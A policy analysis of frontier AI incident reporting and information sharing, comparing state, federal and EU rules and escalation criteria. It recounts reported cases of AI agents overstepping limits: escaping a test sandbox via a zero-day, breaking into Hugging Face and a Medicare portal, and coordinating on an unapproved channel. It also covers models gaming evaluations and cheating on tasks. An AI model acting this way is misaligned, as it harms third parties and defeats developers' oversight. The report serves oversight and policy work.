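# Who should hold information and authority over AI risks that cross institutional boundaries

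## Who can see an AI risk, and who can act on it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When one of their models fails or someone misuses it, the harm often falls on people outside the company, sometimes in another country. Governments have responded with reporting laws, testing institutes and voluntary agreements. All of these depend on institutions sharing information, but the institutions know different things, have different legal powers and do not always trust one another.

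Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model and notices that it keeps returning to one make of industrial controller, a small computer that opens valves and runs pumps. Nothing in the test called for this, so she logs it as odd. Analysts at a security agency (a government body for intelligence, cyber defence or weapons security) know from a classified source that the same controller has a serious flaw and that water companies in several countries rely on it, but they have never seen her log. A regulator has the legal power to order the company to stop using the model, but has heard from neither the engineer nor the analysts. Together they have the information and authority to prevent an accident, but none of them has enough to do so alone.

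Something close to this happened in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the sequence of events. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff did not connect with the announcement. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. When the two companies compared evidence, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. By then, Hugging Face had been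 investigating the attack for four days while the agents responsible were on OpenAI's machines.

### What each party can see and do

| Party | Can observe | Usually cannot observe | May lawfully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Training data, internal tests, logs of model behaviour | Secret intelligence; much of the harm further downstream | Stop, restrict or withdraw their own models |
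| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Anything outside the agreed scope | Test, advise, publish within the agreement |
| Academic scientists | Released models, published findings | Unreleased models, training data, internal incidents | Publish and advise |
| Civil regulators | Reports, public signals, answers to lawful demands | Models in use only inside a company, unless someone reports them | Demand information, fine or order changes, as far as their statute allows |
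| Security agencies | Intelligence on attackers; models that developers submit for testing | Most of what happens inside a company | Gather intelligence, test by agreement, warn people cleared to hear |
| Police | Complaints; evidence that they obtain by legal process | Dangers that have not yet produced a suspected crime | Investigate, seize evidence, make arrests |
| Harmed organisations | Traces in their own systems, if they notice them | Whose model it was, and whether it is still running | Repair their systems, go public, complain, sue |

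Developers have the most direct access to evidence of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what they know and outsiders mostly do not: the data behind a model, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Developers can also act fastest. Five days after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model concerned, a step a company can take without anyone's permission. But developers can still miss warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who build AI agents, found that they were better at spotting risks tied to a product's intended use than broader harms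 to society. Nine of the 35 described the field as too new to have established practices or clear lines of responsibility.

Outside evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one person from Redwood Research, another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on the premises, with about 1,300 transcripts to analyse. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that not wanting to discourage future invitations had influenced its judgement calls in drafting,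 though it stood by its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's later proposal to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. Academic scientists mostly have less access than METR had, and neither they nor outside evaluators can order anyone to act.

Civil regulators have the most trouble seeing internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release. Internal use leaves none of the traces that a public release does, such as user complaints, press coverage and researchers' tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem: regulators need information to oversee internal deployment, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. The paper's clearest example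 is a proposed US federal law that would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if they already knew which company to ask. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before the European Union's powers of enforcement over general-purpose models began that August.

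Security agencies know things that no company does, but they depend largely on a company's invitation to see inside it. A June 2026 executive order has the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of early access, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that this is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, has agreements with five developers, some of which provide versions of their models with weaker safeguards. The Decoder reports more than 40 evaluations, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings. Britain's AI Security Institute has comparable expertise, but *From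 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a minister created it without legislation. Such a body can know a great deal about a model without having the power to stop it.

Police usually act after the harm has happened. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June order directs US prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled cyberattacks. The law firm Pillsbury lists wire fraud among the offences they may charge. Such offences apply more easily to a person who used a model to steal than to a case where an AI agent broke in without being told to.

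An organisation harmed by an AI system may discover the harm itself or learn of it only when someone else reports it. Hugging Face found its intruder, but the Australian government learned from OpenAI in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, in June. The Prime Minister promised that an investigation would examine why official systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

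*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey of 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility to developers, who have the best view of the risks, and to governance actors, who have public authority. The experts also rated competitive pressure and failures of governance among the severe risks, and both groups work under these conditions.

### Custody, admissibility and escalation

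Custody means holding sensitive information, with the duty to protect it and the power to decide who else may see it. In the invented example, the developer has custody of the log and the agency has custody of the intelligence. Custody is too tight if the analysts hear about the log and ask for it, but the company's lawyers refuse. The right people are then talking, but the information still isn't shared. Custody can also be too loose, for example if the company circulates the log so widely that someone who wants to attack a water plant reads it.

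Escalation means passing a warning to a person or body with more power to act on it. It can fail without anyone refusing to act. If an engineer tells her manager, who files the log with forty others, the warning never reaches the regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government-led effort to build very capable AI, proposes giving staff a list, set in advance, of the exact capabilities they must report to the project's leaders. Each listed capability would be a trigger, a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to pass a warning on. The design also includes an emergency channel, modelled on one that intelligence services use for urgent messages, and a dissent channel in which complaints must be resolved, not just filed.

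Admissibility is whether someone may rely on information for a given purpose, and it involves two tests. The first is whether the information is strong enough to justify action. Suppose the agency does warn the regulator but removes everything that might expose its source, leaving only a statement that the model could endanger certain equipment. The regulator still cannot justify a halt on that basis. The second test is whether the law allows the information to be used as evidence against someone. Suppose the regulator halts the model anyway and later wants to fine the company for carelessness. The best proof is the engineer's log, which the company handed over on a promise that nobody would use it to impose a penalty. The regulator may therefore be unable to impose the fine even if the halt was fully justified.

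A remedy for one of these failures does little to fix another, so it is useful to distinguish them. A hotline doesn't help a regulator who has already heard the warning but cannot act on it, and permissive rules of evidence don't help when nobody has sent the relevant log.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, separates three activities:

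- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in several directions, usually voluntary, that takes place before anything in particular has gone wrong.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets a set definition. It runs one way and is usually a legal duty.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time, with the developer's own teams normally in the lead.

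In the example, the engineer's company might ask other developers whether their models show the same interest in controllers (sharing), notify the regulator (reporting), and shut down the test and alert the water companies (response). Doing one does not accomplish the others. For example, according to the brief, a regulator can receive reports but lack the staff to act on any of them.

Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have used a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. In slides shown at a US government workshop in May 2026, the Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It would prefer to keep reports of most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not)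 in voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

That warning is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and its preference for narrow definitions and long deadlines suits them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that where a report requires little more than a date and a short summary, the law can cover many more events, including some that have not yet harmed anyone. Their concern that officials will hear nothing until people are hurt looks more pressing, after the summer of 2026, than the Forum's concern that trivial reports will overwhelm officials.

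### Why information stays where it is

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made the early case for sharing more of this information in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They argued that reporting would make risks known, push careless developers towards better practice, and let policymakers see what they are regulating. Under their scheme, only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers who contributed information of their own. A government recipient would need the security to protect the material, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and independence. Few of the bodies in the table above have all four. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also openly discussed why companies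 would be reluctant to report.

Companies have a legitimate interest in commercial secrecy, since an incident log can reveal how a model works, but secrecy is also a convenient reason to withhold information. Outsiders who cannot read a redacted passage have no good way to tell whether the redaction is honest or self-serving. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to show how companies can shape which risks they study, what they disclose and which findings the public believes. An analysis in Lawfare warned that the trade-secret exceptions in four transparency bills could make the bills backfire.

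Fear of liability, like fear for reputation, can discourage companies from reporting risks. A report may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a duty to disclose test results can tempt a company to test less thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours, which would legally protect those who report in good faith from some penalties or liability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks for similar assurance that participants will not face disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk. Arnold and Llerena also observe that while reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

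Governments also withhold information. Classification stops the analysts in the example from telling the engineer why her log matters, and it can keep one part of a government from seeing what another part knows. MLex reported complaints from technology companies and policy groups about too little transparency from Washington over the release of frontier models, and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Privacy law also restricts sharing when the evidence consists of users' conversations, since a log that shows a dangerous request may identify the person who made it.

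An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as a working method for disabling the controller. Withholding it may be right, but someone has to decide when. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that without a procedure for making that decision, the exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective secrecy.

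Warnings can also be delayed because the sender doesn't know whom to tell. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from official emails. The agent broke in on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. The company then waited about four weeks, until 10 September, to report it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thought it better to warn people with partial information. OpenAI sent its report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Word took about another week to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, which brought the delay after sending to about nine days. The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI had recorded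 the breach, and a duty to report what it knew would have done little to shorten it.

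## When the law requires a report

A reporting duty has to specify a trigger, a deadline and a receiving body, which is the office a developer must notify, whether or not that office can act on what it learns. Three American states have specified these for frontier developers. The European Union has two sets of rules, and a bill in Congress would replace the state duties with a single federal one. Most of the triggers depend on harm that has already happened, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach.

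### The rules compared

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
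- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. So deception is the only event on the list that a company might have to report before anyone gets hurt.

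New York and Illinois copied this definition but shortened the deadline. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, but legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

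When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A company in California that spends three weeks working out whether a strange event qualifies as an incident can argue that it has not yet discovered one. In New York, it would have to report as soon as the evidence supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

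Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. A serious incident is a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

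A separate article of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including a separate one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

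| Rule | Trigger | Latest date for the first report | Receiving body | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same definition | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same definition | 72 hours after reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
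| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | December 2027 or August 2028, by type of system |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | August 2025 for the underlying duty; August 2026 for its enforcement |
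| FRONTIER Act, US bill | Critical safety incident, with a wider definition | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not yet law |

The starting date for California's law comes from CalMatters (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records that Hochul signed the New York amendments on 27 March 2026. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table's 72-hour period comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed that May.

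The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of reportable event but removes the condition of death or injury from two of them. A company would have to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control, even if no harm followed. The penalty could reach $1 million per day of violation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Under Secretary, a new post, would both write the regulations and receive the reports. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace.

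It is uncertain whether HB9925 will pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in early September. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Until Congress passes a reporting law, the state definition is the one that applies in the United States.

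### The Hugging Face breach

The internal test that led to the breach used ExploitGym, a benchmark that assigns specific attack tasks to a model in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena report that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in the company's public products, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one.

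The agents found a zero-day vulnerability, a previously unknown software flaw, and used it to reach the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face. At first they appeared to be after the answers to the benchmark, which were easier to steal than to work out. No human seems to have told them to do any of this. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from end to end. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, eight days after the attack ended. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

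OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published fuller reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also revised the earlier account of their motive, finding that they seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked and that the answer keys mattered less.

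### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. But the three states share a definition, so the answer would be much the same in New York or Illinois next year.

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so the breach was not reportable as weight theft, materialised catastrophic risk or loss of control. The last exclusion is awkward. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but under the statute, losing control of a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The remaining clause covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena test the breach against each of that clause's conditions, all of which must be met.

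The agents may have used deceptive techniques against their developer, since they got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. They may instead have simply used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The clause also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but this gives OpenAI limited protection. Its researchers wanted to see whether the agents could hack specified targets inside a sandbox, and as far as anyone knows, the design did not include an attack on a real company.

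The hardest condition to satisfy is that the conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does. They reason that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and that an incident with little financial loss and no injuries is far from one with 50 casualties. There is a case for the opposite view, because the statute's three routes to catastrophe include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The damage was not on a catastrophic scale, but a risk can increase before it causes that damage.

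METR's findings strengthen the case for a duty to report but do not settle it. OpenAI's controls included keeping the agents apart, and the agents plainly defeated that control by trading 70,000 messages. It is less clear that they deceived anyone, because they may not have concealed the message board, even though OpenAI had not approved it. The revised motive also hints at deception, since an agent that studies how a scorer works may be learning what will pass for a solution, and the developer relies on the score. Some 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which is better evidence of catastrophic risk than one agent going astray. A regulator could now make a respectable argument that the clause applied, but OpenAI's lawyers could still reasonably dispute it.

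That uncertainty also affects the deadline. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report. But if only the later investigation showed that the event was deceptive or catastrophic, the company could say that its 15 days began then. The more a definition depends on an investigation's findings, the later the reporting period starts. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that the law makes companies establish, before they report, what the reports should reveal.

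California might not have learned much from a compulsory report anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary announcement already covered most of that. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would also have needed: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to restart the tests. They propose letting agencies investigate and specify by regulation what a report must contain.

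Europe's Code of Practice might have come closer to requiring a report, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches does not depend on showing deception. It is less clear how the Code applies to an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report by 23 July, because it covers "loss of control". But the bill does not define that phrase, and Arnold and Llerena warn against making reports depend on terms so hard to define.

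### Ten incidents and eight criteria

One breach cannot show whether the definitions fail in general. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked at ten incidents. They built their own set of criteria from AI law and from older reporting systems in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, cutting 27 candidate considerations down to eight. An assessor works through them in order:

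1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does existing regulation exclude this kind of use, for example by the military?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone remove its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
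5. Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and is it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" here means that governments need to coordinate. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

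| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Researchers reached an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
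| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign below the level for escalation |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use excluded |
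| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used generative AI | Escalate | Related incidents, spread across borders, irreversible effects |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Related incidents, spread across borders, irreversible effects |

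Before the school shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the user. Gomez and colleagues treat the AI system as a place where someone could have spotted the danger, not as part of what caused it. The case therefore fails the opening question about causation, and the other questions are never applied. This is a consistent way to sort harms that AI has caused, but a scheme about when to pass on warnings should not leave out a credible warning that nobody passed on. The state laws have the same gap, since none of their four events covers a company that notices a dangerous person and does nothing.

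Gomez and colleagues explain the difficult cases by arguing that a threshold can work only if someone holds data in which the harm would show up, and people agree on what counts as that harm and how to score it. Psychological harm is their main example. Existing severity scales don't describe emotional dependence or distress well, so an assessor cannot score them, and a threshold based on the score is never reached. With the Russian campaigns, the problem was the data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the campaigns, and pooling every AI developer's logs would not have revealed the pattern.

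This is a useful diagnosis, but ten chosen cases cannot show how often the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues picked incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. The two Russian cases share an entry in the incident database, so they are hardly independent. The sample also lacks trivial events, which would have shown how many false alarms the criteria raise. The decision to escalate can also depend on the assessors' judgement. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the severe level in any single category on the published scale, yet both came out as "escalate" because the assessors treated the combined harm as severe.

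The criteria they applied to the incidents were also their own. Their conclusions about SB 53 and the EU AI Act come from reading the texts as they stood in April 2026. That is not a great weakness for this comparison, because the four faults they describe are visible in the texts.

### Triggers before harm

Some reporting rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see only the danger. If someone steals a model's weights, the company may know within hours, but it can't see what the thief does with them on other computers. SB 53 sets a higher threshold for reporting than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote the definition used for whistleblower protections, which counts property damage from stolen weights. The definition used for reporting requires death or bodily injury, so thieves could steal a company's most dangerous model and cause $900 million of damage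 without killing or injuring anyone, and the company would not have to report it.

Gomez and colleagues would require an immediate report, without waiting for harm, when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Their precedent is the short list of diseases, including smallpox, that governments must always report to the World Health Organization. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for stolen model weights and loss of control.

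Arnold and Llerena would go further and ask which events would most change the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would cover many incidents that a short list would miss, and might even cover the opening example, in which an engineer's model keeps returning to one industrial controller. None of the definitions in the table above would require the company to report her odd log.

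One advantage of a short list over the broader test is that a duty officer can apply it in the middle of the night. The list could also include a developer's model entering someone else's computer system without permission, which is as concrete as the other events on it. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on 20 July, without anyone having to decide what the agents intended. The Medicare breach would also have qualified. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before the company wrote to Australia. That report would have gone to an American office, though, and someone there would still have had to pass it on to Australia.

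### Grouping and measurable thresholds

Other incidents fall outside reporting requirements because officials assess each one alone. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate a two or three out of five for severity, and none would justify an international response on its own. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what happens in "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together.

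The EU's financial sector already has rules for this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT failures at banks, insurers and similar firms, and the detailed rules under it require a firm to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. If a faulty update locks a few thousand customers out of their accounts on Monday and again on Thursday, each outage might be too small to report on its own, but the firm has to assess them together.

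DORA also deals with a third fault that Gomez and colleagues identify, which is thresholds that nobody can test in practice. To apply the EU AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant duty in EU law, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of such breaches in its own data. California has the opposite problem. Its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are perfectly clear, but they are so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people and causing documented psychological harm falls well below them. As Gomez and colleagues report them, DORA's thresholds sit in between:

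- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- more than 24 hours' duration
- two or more EU countries affected
- more than €100,000 in financial impact

A bank can measure these while an incident is still going on. Frontier developers could adopt the method more easily than the numbers, because quite minor faults in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will exceed the threshold of 100,000 affected clients, while the theft of a model's weights might affect no users at all. A bank can also group related failures itself because it sees all of them, but the same weakness in AI models may show up once at each of five companies, and only a body that receives reports from all five can connect them.

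### Alarms on abnormal rates

Some harms have no start date that a company could report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowering the user in fewer than one in 1,000, though the proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". If a law treats them as incidents, the duty to report always applies and officials learn nothing from it. If it doesn't, officials may never hear about them.

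Banks face a comparable problem with fraud, which never stops. They monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI by first agreeing on the categories of harm, then measuring them continuously, and finally defining as reportable a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level. Agreeing on the categories first is important because OpenAI's signs of mental distress and Anthropic's measure of disempowerment only partly overlap, so nobody can currently add the two companies' figures together or compare them.

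This is the least developed of the alternatives, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the data it would need is lacking. Too few incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines, and the companies hold most of the relevant conversations. More fundamentally, an alarm triggered by change treats whatever was happening when measurement began as acceptable. If half a million people a week are already at risk, the alarm won't go off as long as that number stays steady. A fixed ceiling would help, but someone would have to decide how many at-risk users are tolerable, and no regulator has shown much willingness to do so.

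### The case for narrow triggers

There are serious reasons to keep legal triggers narrow, and not all of them come from companies trying to avoid trouble. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". When a duty is vague, deciding whether an event qualifies can occupy lawyers and security engineers for days, even if the report itself has only four items and takes an hour to fill in. Those engineers may be the same ones who are trying to contain the event.

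Arnold and Llerena accept part of this. They would let a company send a bare notice if a full report would interfere with its response, and follow up once the incident is over. They also think many events, including breaches like Hugging Face's, could wait longer than 72 hours, which puts them closer to California than to New York. A slower timetable seems right for the detailed account but less so for the notice, because Hugging Face spent four days investigating an attacker that OpenAI could have identified.

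The other familiar worry, that the receiving body would get too many reports, is a much stronger argument against vague triggers than against early ones. Models often misbehave during testing. METR has reported that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and in one case a model that was supposed to update a web application submitted a screenshot of a fake version instead. If a law made every surprising or dishonest act reportable, the receiving body would get so many reports like these that it might miss the next incident like the one at Hugging Face. A law that required a report when a model broke into another company would cover few of these cases.

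The amount of reporting the present laws produce is still unknown. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary of incidents that officials have reviewed. Given how the law defines an incident, that summary will probably be very short.

The best argument for limiting reporting requirements is that they tempt companies to test less thoroughly, since a company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it to report. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation of the kind that regulators want developers to run. The state definition offers some protection by excluding behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, so a developer can test for deception without reporting every instance the test elicits. But the exclusion also gives companies a reason to describe the purpose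 of their tests as broadly as possible.

Arnold and Llerena answer that the law should set minimum requirements for testing as well as reporting, and should let companies submit findings in anonymous or combined form. They also favour reports at regular intervals, because these do not penalise a company for discovering something. States have begun to require such reports. SB 53 requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. But it lets each developer set out in its own published framework how it will assess that risk, so a company that commits to little and does only a brief assessment has little to report.

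## How a developer decides whether to warn anyone

Reporting laws leave much to the developer's judgement. The Hugging Face breach may have fallen outside California's law, and no state definition covers a user who appears to be planning a murder. In such cases, the developer sets and applies the first test of admissibility, which is how strong the evidence must be before it warns anyone.

### What developers have promised governments

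Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Few developers promise in these policies to tell a government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the policies in late 2025 and found such a promise at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

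Anthropic made a firmer promise than Google DeepMind. Its policy stated that it "will notify" a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protection than ASL-2, the standard it applied to less dangerous models. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities, but only if a model reached a critical capability level (the point at which the company thinks a capability could do severe harm) and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would make frontier AI safer. Google DeepMind itself judges whether each condition is met. If it finds a dangerous capability and adds a safeguard it considers adequate, it has no unmitigated risk to report, even though a government might well want to check whether the safeguard works.

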